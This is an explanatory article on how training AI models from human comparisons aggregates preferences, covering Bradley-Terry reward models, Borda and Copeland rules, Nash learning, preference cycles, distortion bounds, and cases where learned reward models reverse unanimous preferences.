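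Dev could try a month with the heating and a month without it before ranking the two. If he still doesn't mind the cold, the planner can accept his answer or overrule it. Overruling it requires a view of what is good for Dev that doesn't come from his ranking, and a planner with that power could also dismiss the preferences of anyone whose way of life seemed too modest.

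## How does training on human comparisons produce a single ranking?

Training on human comparisons produces a single ranking by giving each response one score that fits everybody's answers as closely as possible. If the scores can take any values and people compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank the responses by Borda count. That ranking respects unanimous preferences, but it can overrule a majority, and the scores don't measure how much anyone gains from a response.

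### From comparisons to scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method of this kind. It starts with a language model that can already produce text, and has three steps:

1. Annotators read a prompt with two responses and choose the response they prefer.
2. Developers fit a reward model, which gives each response a number, to the choices of all the annotators together.
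3. Developers train the language model to produce responses with high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. If r(y) is the reward of response y, the chance that an annotator prefers y to z is

P(y over z) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To fit the rewards, developers minimise a loss that adds up the following term for every comparison in the data:

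log(1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

The term is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the chosen response's reward is 2 higher, and 2.13 when it is 2 lower.

Each annotator's answer is ordinal, but the rewards are numbers. The gaps between rewards come from how often annotators choose one response over another. If 73% choose y over z and there are no other responses, y's reward is about 1 higher than z's, however strongly the annotators feel.

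Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It uses the same loss, but replaces each reward with a constant times the logarithm of the factor by which training has multiplied the response's probability.

### Borda count with five annotators

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count. Their theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared, and each response can take any score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the central equation behind this result to Ernst Zermelo's work in the 1920s.

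Suppose three annotators rank response A over B over C, and two rank B over C over A. The table shows, for each pair of responses, how many of the five annotators prefer each one.

| | Over A | Over B | Over C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 2 | – | 5 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 2 |

A is the Condorcet winner because a majority prefers it to each of the other options, B and C. But B has the highest Borda count, so it gets the highest score.

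At the minimum of the loss, each response's predicted win rates against the others add up to the same total as its actual win rates, because otherwise a small change to its score would lower the loss. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted total, since its predicted chance of winning is higher against every opponent. The scores therefore rank the responses by their actual totals, which are the Borda counts divided by the number of annotators.

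Setting A's score at 0, the best fit gives B about 0.31 and C about −1.24.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

A's two shares add up to 120% in both columns, but the model ranks B above A even though a majority prefers A. With one score per response, it cannot match all three percentages, and B's unanimous win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

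Whether this is a fault depends on what the ranking is for. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses over polarising ones, with the familiar drawback that bland responses may do well. In this example, two people rank A last and nobody ranks B last.

If everyone prefers B to C, Borda count ranks B above C. Each person also prefers B to everything they rank below C, so B gets more points than C from each of them. A reward model can violate this guarantee if its form restricts the scores it can assign.

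Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three people who favour A report that they prefer A to C and C to B, B's count falls to 5 and A wins with 6.

Finite scores exist only if people disagree enough that, however the responses are divided into two groups, each group contains a response that somebody prefers to one in the other group. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero (2026) found in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* that 1,320 of the 1,399 sets of comparisons in OpenAI's CoVal dataset meet this condition.

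### When some pairs come up more often

Developers often draw the responses for comparison from a language model, which produces some answers more often than others. Halpern and colleagues show that the scores then follow a weighted Borda count, which is the chance that a response beats another drawn at random from the same model.

In the example, suppose a share c of the drawn responses are C. If a response compared with itself counts as a tie, B's average win rate minus A's is 0.5c − 0.1. B therefore ranks first if C makes up more than 20% of the draws, and A ranks first if C makes up less. Everyone's preferences are the same in both cases, and no one prefers C to B.

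Near-duplicates have the same effect. A language model may generate dozens of slightly different versions of one answer, and each version adds to that answer's share of the comparisons. This problem arises in practice because Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition.

The weighted count still assumes that developers draw the two responses independently and that the same population judges every pair. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation* warns that different groups of annotators may judge different pairs. If only the two people who favour B compared A with B, the data would show a unanimous preference for B.

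Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, a step that looks like data cleaning. This changes the rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. A wins two contests, B one and C none, so the winner changes to A.

### From scores to a model's behaviour

A high score for a response doesn't guarantee that the trained model will usually give it. If training reaches its optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where r is the response's score and β sets the weight of the scores relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

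| Starting chances of A, B, C | β | Final chances of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1 | 38%, 51%, 11% |
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 10 | 5%, 95%, 0% |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 1 | 58%, 39%, 3% |

In the middle row, the response with a slightly higher score becomes almost certain. In the bottom row, A remains the most likely response because the starting model already gave it the highest probability.

Holliday and colleagues treat each training method as a voting rule that takes the starting model as an input alongside people's preferences. They show that DPO puts responses in Borda order if everyone ranks all of them and the starting model gives them equal probability. But DPO violates two conditions on how probabilities may change when another annotator joins. The standard probabilistic version of Borda count satisfies both.

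### Nash learning and maximal lotteries

Developers can avoid compressing people's preferences into one score per response. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposed predicting the share of people who prefer one response to another, and then choosing the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. A policy here is a set of probabilities for the possible responses. The method solves

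max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′)

where P(π over π′) is the chance that a random person prefers a response drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This describes a game between two policies, and the solution is its Nash equilibrium. Neither player has an advantage, because both have the same options. The equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half the time against any other policy, as *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes.

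Peter Fishburn studied the same rule in 1984 under the name maximal lotteries. His version uses the margin of victory, which is the share of people who prefer the first response minus the share who prefer the second. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain that the two versions are equivalent because each margin is twice the win rate, minus one. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that they remain equivalent when people who are indifferent choose at random. The match is exact only without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

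With the five annotators, Nash learning always produces A, because three of them prefer it to each alternative. The other two get their last choice every time.

If no response beats all the others, the equilibrium mixes several of them, and gaining support can then make a response less likely. Suppose five people have these rankings:

- Two people: A, B, C
- One person: B, C, A
- One person: C, A, B
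- One person: C, B, A

Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by three votes to two, so each response has a one-third chance of being chosen. If the last person then moves A above B, A beats B by four votes to one, but A's chance falls to 20% and C's rises to 60%, because C still beats A.

Holliday and colleagues prove that Nash learning has this defect exactly when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is below a certain strength. DPO never has it. They also show that the order in which developers train on two batches of comparisons can change the result of Nash learning but not of DPO.

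### How often do majorities form cycles?

A reward model can rank every pair of responses as the majority does only if the majority preferences don't form a cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that the absence of a cycle is also sufficient when there are no ties.

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the familiar cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the vote. To match these vote shares, each response would need a score about 0.69 higher than the one it beats. This is impossible because the score gaps around the cycle must add up to zero. If the pairs are sampled equally, the best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% split for every pair.

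People can rank three responses in six ways, excluding ties. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible mixtures of these rankings produce a cycle. If each annotator ranks the three responses at random, the chance of a cycle is 5.6% with three annotators and approaches 8.8% as the number of annotators grows.

The number of responses matters far more. With three or more annotators, Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. (Dong and colleagues mistakenly describe this result as a limit in the number of annotators.) The chance that one response beats all the others approaches zero. With three annotators, it shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

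These results assume that annotators draw their rankings independently from the same random process, and that no response's popularity weight exceeds another's by more than a fixed factor. A very large set then contains many responses of nearly equal appeal, and cycles form easily among them. A cycle among poor responses may not matter. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all. The theorem rules out a reward model that matches every majority preference across such a large set, but it doesn't show that the best response is usually unclear.

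A reward model may also be unable to distinguish some responses. Dong and colleagues show that a coarse internal representation loses real differences between responses, while a finer one reveals more preference cycles that no set of scores can fit. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, total error was often smallest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Distortion

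Even a perfect record of everyone's comparisons leaves out how much the choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and might mention Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users are well off and would rather read something else. If each of them loses 1 unit of utility and each of the other 20% gains 50, mentioning the grants raises average utility by 9.2. If the 20% gain only 2 each, mentioning the grants lowers the average by 0.4. The comparisons are the same in both cases, four to one against mentioning the grants.

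*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility a method can lose. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that the method always achieves at least half of the highest possible average utility.

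In their model, each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each person's choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own utilities multiplied by β. This β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer, and has nothing to do with the β used in training. The main bounds depend on one quantity:

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

| Method | Distortion with unlimited data |
|---|---|
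| Any method that gets one comparison per person | At least D when there are many responses |
| Nash learning | At most D |
| RLHF with no limit on leaving the starting model | More than D, at most D² |
| RLHF with such a limit | Can grow exponentially with β |
| RLHF if the choice of one response in a pair affects the other | No upper limit |

If people choose their worst response over their best one in 1% of comparisons, β is about 4.6. D is then about 2.34, so Nash learning guarantees 43% of the best possible average. With no limit on how far the trained model can move from the starting model, the upper bound for RLHF is about 5.5, which guarantees only 18%.

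Some loss is unavoidable because strong preferences have a limited effect on choices. Suppose 19% of people value response *a* at 1 and every other response at 0, while the other 81% value *a* at 0 and every other response at 0.1. With β at 4.6, the minority chooses *a* 99% of the time, while the majority chooses the alternative only 61% of the time. Choices between any two responses then split almost exactly 50–50, so the pooled comparisons don't reveal that *a* has an average utility of 0.19, against 0.08 for each of the others.

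The exponential loss under RLHF arises when the comparisons don't match the choice the model has to make. For example, most comparisons might involve a response that the starting model almost never gives, and the limit on how far training can change the model keeps that response rare. The model then has to choose between two other responses whose scores depend mainly on how they did against the rare one. Nash learning avoids this by comparing the available policies with each other.

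Some groups can get poor results even when the population average is good. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give a method that achieves the bound D for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap. For a group whose members share a favourite response, the distortion can approach 1. The method needs only one comparison per person, but each person's group memberships must be known, and it cannot help when everyone must receive the same response. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning.

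Distortion itself relies on interpersonal comparisons, because Gölz and colleagues average utilities across people. They also use the same β for everyone, so someone who chooses more consistently counts as having a stronger preference, even though that person might just be paying closer attention.

### Asking how much better a response is

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, argue that annotators should say how much better one response is than another. A developer with limited room to change a model may have to choose between correcting dangerous medical advice on one prompt and improving the style on two others. Ordinal comparisons favor the style improvements, two wins to one, because they don't record how much each improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method using only ordinal comparisons can always select the model that a person would prefer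 overall.

The Bradley-Terry model doesn't capture how much is at stake in a comparison, because it infers the gap between two responses' scores from how often people prefer one to the other. Nearly everyone will prefer a response without a spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The fitted gaps would be similar although the stakes are very different.

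Whitfill and Slocum asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected more than 25,000 answers. The annotators reported that naming an amount took 6–10% longer than just choosing between the responses. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on ordinal choices. This is good evidence that the amounts are not just noise, but it doesn't show that they measure benefit, because the first model was trained on the same quantity it was tested on. The annotators also didn't have to pay the amounts they named.

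Combining such answers across a group requires a further assumption about what a dollar is worth to each person. Whitfill and Slocum assume that a dollar always has the same value to the person paying it, and they divide each annotator's amounts by the standard deviation of those amounts, so that everyone's amounts have the same variance. Suppose Ana would pay $10 for A instead of B, and Ben would pay $4 for B instead of A. The raw sum favours A. If the standard deviation is $5 for Ana and $1 for Ben, the adjusted amounts are 2 and 4, which favour B.

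The raw sum gives more influence to people who can afford to pay more, while the adjustment assumes that everyone's preferences vary equally in strength. Whitfill and Slocum avoid the choice by treating the developer's preference alone as the goal. If the annotators are themselves stakeholders, somebody has to choose between the two methods, and collecting more amounts will not show which one to use.

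### How training differs from an election

Voting theory usually assumes a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, identify several ways in which training departs from this:

| | Election | Training on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Options | A fixed, finite list | Samples from an unlimited range of prompts and responses |
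| Participants | A fixed set of voters | Annotators who may not represent the users |
| Information | Often a full ranking from each voter | A few pairs from each annotator |
| Result | One or more winners | A score for any response, including new ones |

Dai and Fleisig consider strategic voting a less pressing concern when there are so many possible responses. Which option wins also matters less than whether the scores are sensible for prompts no annotator has seen.

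*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) adds, citing Dai and Fleisig, that the model changes while developers are collecting the data. This is like an election in which early votes change the candidates. Halpern and colleagues stress that people experience the trained model, not the reward model, so a reward model with good properties may still produce a trained model that lacks them.

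Dai and Fleisig redefine unanimity for reward models. If everyone in the population prefers one response to another by more than some margin, the reward model must score it higher by more than that margin, even if no annotator has compared the two. This is much more demanding than Borda count's guarantee, which covers only responses that annotators have already compared.

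## Do learned reward models respect unanimous preferences?

Learned reward models do not always respect unanimous preferences. A model that can give every response its own score respects them if the data is balanced, but one that calculates scores from features can rank one response above another that everyone prefers. Researchers have proved that this can happen in several simple kinds of model, and it happened in about 2% of unanimous pairs in an experiment on real rankings.

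Bradley-Terry scores respect unanimous preferences when each response gets its own score, fitted without features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) credits this result to Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020). It holds because, with balanced data, the scores rank responses by Borda count, which respects unanimity. But this method gives no score to a response that nobody has compared, and a reward model constantly has to score new responses.

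### Scores calculated from features

To score new responses, a reward model describes each response by a list of numbers, its features, and calculates the score from them. In the simplest design, a pretrained language model with its final layer removed supplies the features, and training fits one weight to each. With weights θ₁, θ₂, … and features x₁, x₂, …, the score of response y is

r(y) = θ₁x₁(y) + θ₂x₂(y) + …

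Ge and colleagues call the study of voting under this restriction linear social choice. Each annotator ranks the responses according to their own weights, which the developer cannot see, and the rule must produce a single set of weights for the group.

A linear reward model cannot produce every ranking of responses, whatever its weights. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give an example with three responses whose values on a single feature are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight ranks them from 2 down to 0 and a negative weight reverses the order, so the middle response can never come first. With two features, a linear model can produce at most 30 of the 720 possible rankings of six responses.

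If everyone put the middle response first, any weight would violate a unanimous preference. Ge and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every annotator's ranking fits some set of weights. Any one annotator's weights then satisfy all the unanimous preferences, so suitable weights always exist. They show that the usual training method can fail to find such weights.

Their condition, which they call Pareto optimality, applies the weak Pareto principle to scores. If every annotator strictly prefers one response to another, the preferred response must get the higher score.

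### A pair that everyone ranks the same way

The counterexample starts with three responses, a, b and c, with feature values (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Each has a slightly altered copy, labelled a′, b′ and c′. Ge and colleagues do not specify the size of the alterations. In this version, the first feature of each copy is 0.1 lower than the original's, and the second feature of c′ is also 0.05 higher.

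Three annotators rank the six responses:

- Ana and Ben: a, a′, b, b′, c′, c
- Chloe: c′, c, b′, b, a′, a

Weights of 1 and 3 produce Ana and Ben's ranking, and weights of −1 and 0 produce Chloe's. (The published proof uses weights of 1 and 1 for the larger group, which would put c above c′. Nasipuri and colleagues note that the error can be corrected without affecting the theorem.) All three annotators prefer c′ to c, but they disagree about every other pair.

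Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to all 15 pairs gives weights of about 0.42 and 0.09.

| Response | Features | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 10 | 0.93 |
| a′ | (1.9, 1) | 9 | 0.89 |
| b | (1, 1) | 8 | 0.51 |
| b′ | (0.9, 1) | 7 | 0.47 |
| c | (0, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.1, 0.05) | 7 | −0.04 |

The fitted scores rank c above c′, although Ana, Ben and Chloe all prefer c′. Separate scores would have put c′ well ahead, as the Borda counts show. The fitted ranking matches Ana and Ben's on all 14 pairs where Chloe disagrees with them and differs from it only on c and c′, the one pair where all three agree.

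Incomplete data is not to blame, because the fit uses every annotator's full ranking and counts every pair equally.

### Why the disputed pairs win

If everyone agreed on every pair, larger and larger weights would keep lowering the loss, and all the pairs would come out in the right order. Disagreement prevents this because, when two annotators favour a and one favours b, a large gap between the scores of a and b fits the first two annotators better but adds a heavy penalty for the third. Hollender and Kraiczy compare the effect to a limited budget for the size of the weights. The pairs with the most influence over how the fit uses that budget are those whose features are very different or differ in a direction common to many pairs.

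In the example, the features of c and c′ are only 0.11 apart, while the distance within 12 of the 14 disputed pairs is between 0.9 and 2.3. For c′ to score the same as c, the second weight would have to be twice the first. The best weights with that ratio lower the average loss per annotator by about 0.02 on the unanimous pair but raise it by about 0.05 on the other pairs.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that a learned reward model can get even a single annotator's preferences wrong if its weights are explicitly limited. Suppose a, b and c have features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.01, 0.01), and the annotator ranks them a, c, b. If the squares of the two weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, because that separates a from the other two. The model then ranks b above c, although the annotator prefers c.

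The reversal depends on having many responses relative to the number of features. With two features and three responses that don't lie on a straight line, the weights can produce any gaps between the scores, so the reversal doesn't occur, but it can occur with four responses. More generally, Nasipuri and colleagues show that the weights can produce any ranking when the responses outnumber the features by at most one and their features don't line up in some special way. Reward models have thousands of features at most, but they score an almost unlimited number of responses.

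### Which training methods can fail?

The theorem of Ge and colleagues covers methods that minimise a total loss over all the comparisons. The loss for a pair depends on how far the rejected response's score exceeds the chosen one's, and must satisfy two conditions:

- Some gap gives a lower loss than equal scores do.
- The loss is either convex and never falls as the rejected response's score rises, or strictly convex.

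A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. The Bradley-Terry loss meets both conditions, as do the commonly used hinge and exponential losses. For every such loss, there is some set of responses and annotators for which the fitted weights reverse a unanimous preference. The theorem doesn't establish how often this happens.

Direct preference optimisation has no separate reward model, but Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that it has the same aggregation problem because it fits differences in an implicit reward. The theorem itself applies only to linear scores.

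The same construction violates a second condition, pairwise majority consistency. If a ranking agrees with the majority on every pair and some set of weights can produce it, the rule must choose that ranking. In the example, Ana and Ben's ranking meets both requirements, but the fit doesn't produce it.

### Majority votes don't solve it

A developer might try to fix this by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. In the example, all 15 majority votes match Ana and Ben's ranking, so the fit would recover that ranking, which places c′ above c. Ge and colleagues prove that this method satisfies pairwise majority consistency under mild conditions on the loss.

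Every linear rule that uses only the majority's preference on each pair can violate unanimity, because it treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous preference. When every ranking is available, the rule can choose one that respects both. But sometimes the majority preferences form a ranking that no set of weights can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one of them. Ge and colleagues construct a case in which, whatever ranking the rule chooses, the same majority preferences could have come from annotators who all disagreed with that ranking on the same pair.

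Other voting rules also lose their guarantees when they can choose only from the rankings that a reward model's weights can produce. The Kemeny rule, for example, chooses the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with the annotators. It respects unanimity in an ordinary election but may violate it under this restriction.

### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality

The repair that Ge and colleagues propose treats unanimous preferences as fixed requirements and uses majority votes for everything else. It needs to know which response the majority prefers in each pair, and which pairs are unanimous. It then works as follows:

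1. Give each response its Copeland score, the number of other responses it beats by majority vote.
2. Take the response with the highest score and check whether any weights put it first while respecting every unanimous preference. If not, try the response with the next highest score, and so on.
3. Fix the first place, fill the second in the same way, and continue until every response has a place.

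Each check is a linear program, a standard calculation that finds numbers satisfying a list of linear inequalities or shows that none exist. Whenever response y must rank above response z, the program includes the constraint r(y) ≥ r(z) + 1. The gap of 1 excludes ties without excluding any strict ranking the weights can produce, because multiplying all the weights by a large enough number widens every positive gap to at least 1.

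In the example, the Copeland scores are 5 for a, 4 for a′, 3 for b, 2 for b′, 1 for c′ and 0 for c. Every check succeeds at the first attempt. Weights of 10 and 40 satisfy all the requirements and give scores of 60, 59, 50, 49, 1 and 0, in the same order. In the worst case, six responses would need 21 checks, and the number of checks grows roughly with the square of the number of responses.

The method satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. A response that more than half of the annotators rank first comes first in the result, and moving the winner up in an annotator's ranking can't make it lose. But two groups of annotators that produce the same ranking separately can produce a different one when combined.

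The guarantees depend on data that developers rarely have. Annotators usually compare only a few pairs each, so developers have to estimate which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample, or fitting weights to each annotator's answers and using them to fill in the rest of that person's ranking. A small sample can easily make a disputed preference look unanimous. If 10% of the population prefers z to y and everyone else prefers y, five randomly chosen annotators will all prefer y about 59% of the time.

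Nasipuri and colleagues also point out that if no weights respect every apparently unanimous preference, the first check fails for every response and the method returns nothing. The assumption that each annotator's ranking fits some weights rules this out, but a developer can't test that assumption without collecting complete rankings.

### Would a more flexible model help?

Hollender and Kraiczy asked whether the failure occurs only because the formula is so simple. They also changed the voters to principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which some developers write down and use to decide which of two responses is better. A unanimous preference then means that one response is better by every principle.

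It is much more common for one response to beat another on all three principles than for 300 annotators to all prefer the same one. But a response that is more helpful, more honest and more harmless is not a Pareto improvement if some stakeholder prefers the other response for another reason, such as its length.

Their first result covers polynomial scores, which can include squares, products and higher powers of the features. For any fixed degree, there are responses for which the fitted polynomial reverses a unanimous preference. This holds for the Bradley-Terry loss, and more generally for any loss that is strictly convex, bounded below, differentiable and increasing at zero.

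Suppose the two features are helpfulness, h, and harmlessness, s, and the principle of helpfulness has two-thirds of the weight. The developer's data consists mostly of responses along several parallel lines, on each of which harmlessness falls by two units for every unit that helpfulness rises. The formula −h − s then rises by 1 for each unit of helpfulness, so on each line it ranks the more helpful responses higher, as the heavier principle requires. Hollender and Kraiczy choose the responses' positions so that this formula is the only polynomial of its degree that gives these responses the same scores as an unrestricted fit would.

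Both principles favour a new response that is 0.001 higher than an existing one on both features. But the formula scores the new response 0.002 lower, and the fitted polynomial is close enough to the formula to rank it lower too. In effect, the polynomial has learned to reward harm because harm and helpfulness occurred together in most of the data.

This takes four responses for a polynomial of degree 1, eight for degree 2 and 112 for degree 10. For any set of responses, a polynomial of high enough degree could give each one its own score and avoid the mistake. But a higher-degree polynomial can fit the known responses more freely, so they constrain its scores for new responses less.

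The second result covers neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, each of which outputs zero up to a threshold and then increases in a straight line. A network with two or more units divides the possible features into regions and uses a different linear formula in each. For every fixed number of units, Hollender and Kraiczy construct responses for which the network reverses a unanimous preference if its parameters stay within a certain finite limit. The construction needs 27 responses for two units and 1,683 for ten.

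Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of deeper networks and of transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, but have not proved it. Their proofs also keep the features fixed, but developers often train the features together with the scores.

### Balancing the comparisons

Changing the data can restore unanimity even with linear scores. The direction of the difference between two responses' features determines which voters prefer which response, and the size of the difference affects how much the comparison influences the fit.

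Hollender and Kraiczy prove that the fitted weights respect every unanimous preference if the comparisons cover all directions evenly and all the differences have the same length. The result also requires that at least two voters have different preferences and that the loss satisfy conditions that the Bradley-Terry loss meets. The guarantee also applies to pairs not in the data, as long as the voters' preferences on those pairs follow the same weights.

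The proof starts from the assumption that every voter likes a certain change in the features but the fitted weights count against it. Rotating the weights towards that change, while keeping their overall size the same, can then bring them closer to every voter's own weights. When the comparisons are evenly distributed in all directions, each voter's part of the loss depends only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and that voter's weights, and this loss falls as the angle shrinks. The rotation therefore lowers the loss for every voter, so the original weights can't have been the best fit.

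The earlier counterexample is far from balanced. When each comparison is taken as a change toward the option Ana prefers, the 14 disputed ones all point between 0° and 48° from the axis of the first feature, while the unanimous one points at 153°.

A developer can easily make the differences equal in length by rescaling each one before fitting the scores. This matters because with uneven lengths, the Bradley-Terry fit can fail even when the directions are perfectly uniform. Covering the directions is harder. A few hundred comparisons could cover them reasonably well with two features, but with 768 features there are more than 10²³⁰ combinations of increases and decreases, and no dataset could include an example of each. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest giving more weight to rare directions or collecting more comparisons in those directions, but they leave open how much data would be enough.

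Balancing gives extra weight to comparisons that rarely occur in practice, which reduces the influence of common ones. The model may therefore respect unanimous preferences but fit ordinary requests less well.

Pairwise majority consistency can still fail with balanced data, but Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it is desirable in that case. If 51% of voters have one set of weights and 49% have another, the condition requires the result to follow the first group completely, and a shift of two percentage points would reverse the result. A compromise between the two groups may be better.

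### Richer features

A reward model can't respect a preference between two responses that have the same features, because it must give them the same score. Dong and colleagues split a model's avoidable error into two parts. The first comes from the information lost when the features don't distinguish between responses. The second remains because a single set of scores can't match the preferences that the features do reveal.

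In the paper's example of a cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the three responses have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With only the first feature, the model can't distinguish A from C, so it can't detect the cycle. With both features it can distinguish all three, but no scores fit the cycle. Either way, the best fit gives all three the same score, so adding the second feature moves the error from the part due to the missing feature to the part due to the cycle, without reducing the total.

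This trade-off is not a reason to avoid richer features when the aim is to respect unanimity, because the extra error comes from disputed preferences, and separate scores respect unanimous preferences even when majority preferences form cycles. Dong and colleagues measured prediction error and cycles, but not reversals of unanimous preferences. They also found that training the features and scores together doesn't guarantee the best balance between the two parts.

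### Measured reversals

Nasipuri and colleagues counted actual reversals in data from the Habermas Machine, an AI system meant to help people find common ground. In each of the 2,710 elections in the data, five people ranked four statements written by a language model. For each trial, the researchers drew 500 elections at random, used a fixed language model to turn each question and statement into 768 features, and fitted one set of weights to all 2,000 statements.

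| Method | Unanimous pairs reversed | Other majority preferences reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry fit with linear scores | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| Nasipuri and colleagues' method | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The overall error rates imply that about a quarter of the pairs, roughly 750 in each trial, were unanimous. The Bradley-Terry fit therefore reversed about 17 of them, a small share, but separate scores fitted to the same complete rankings would have reversed none.

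Their method can add a correction to the linear score of each known response. In the earlier example with feature values of 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the middle response would put it first. The method searches for weights and corrections that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as the cycles allow, while keeping the corrections small overall. New responses have no corrections, so the method also penalises weights that would get the known comparisons wrong without corrections. The table counts the reversals with the corrections removed.

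The comparison between the methods is of limited value because the researchers counted reversals on the same rankings they used to fit the weights. Their method directly penalises reversals, and with 768 weights and 2,000 statements, it may partly be memorising the data. Testing both methods on elections left out of the fitting would show whether the improvement carries over to new statements.

The 2.24% is also not an estimate for the reward models behind commercial chatbots, which usually have much larger networks and can adjust their features during training. More flexible features could lower the rate, while a wider range of prompts could raise it. A developer could measure the rate by setting aside pairs on which several annotators all agreed and counting how many the reward model reverses.

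### How much does a reversal matter?

Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical and say they did not aim to outperform existing methods. The counterexamples involve carefully placed responses with almost identical features, and the fitted scores differ only slightly. In the six-response example, the model predicts a 49% chance that someone prefers c′ to c, when it should be 100%.

Later training can enlarge a small error. If c and c′ start out equally likely and the scores have ten times the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, c′ ends up only about 68% as likely as c. Responses with similar features can also differ in ways that matter a great deal. Suppose two answers to a medical question are identical except that one recommends 5 mg of a drug and the other 50 mg. Everyone would prefer the correct dose, but features that mainly reflect topic and tone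 might barely distinguish the two.

Halpern and colleagues accept that perfect agreement is rare in large groups, but argue that unanimity is the strongest possible signal of consensus and that every standard voting rule respects it.

Learned reward models can also reverse preferences that are nearly unanimous. If the example had 300 annotators instead of three, and five of them switched to preferring c to c′, the fitted model would still rank c above c′, against the preference of 98% of the annotators. In large groups, near-unanimous preferences are far more common than unanimous ones, and a test that counted only unanimous pairs would miss these reversals.

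Such a test would also miss some Pareto improvements. Ge and colleagues assume that annotators rank responses without ties, so an indifferent annotator has to pick one. If four annotators prefer one response and an indifferent fifth picks at random, the pair will look disputed half the time, and the condition will then allow the model to rank the two responses either way.

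## How have systems with named stakeholders combined their preferences, and can harm to each be checked?

Some systems build a model of each stakeholder and let the models vote on every decision, while others average the stakeholders' utilities. Both start with a separate set of preferences for each person, so a developer can check whether the result harms a particular person. The check requires an accurate model of that person, including how much each decision matters to them.

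### A vote on every food donation

The nonprofit 412 Food Rescue sends volunteers to collect donated food and deliver it to organisations that need it. Someone has to choose which organisation gets each donation. Choosing the nearest one saves the volunteer a long drive, but always doing so may leave poorer areas with less. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year of work with donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff to design an algorithm for this choice.

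Each participant built a model of their own priorities, partly by comparing pairs of possible recipients described by seven features, including distance, local poverty and the time since the last donation. When a new donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients, and a Borda count combines the rankings. Staff then see the recommendations with an explanation.

Unlike a linear reward model, this procedure respects every preference that all the participants' models share, even between recipients nobody has compared. But the guarantee applies to the preferences the models predict, which may differ from the participants' actual preferences. Lee and colleagues also found that the way people build their models may influence the beliefs they express.

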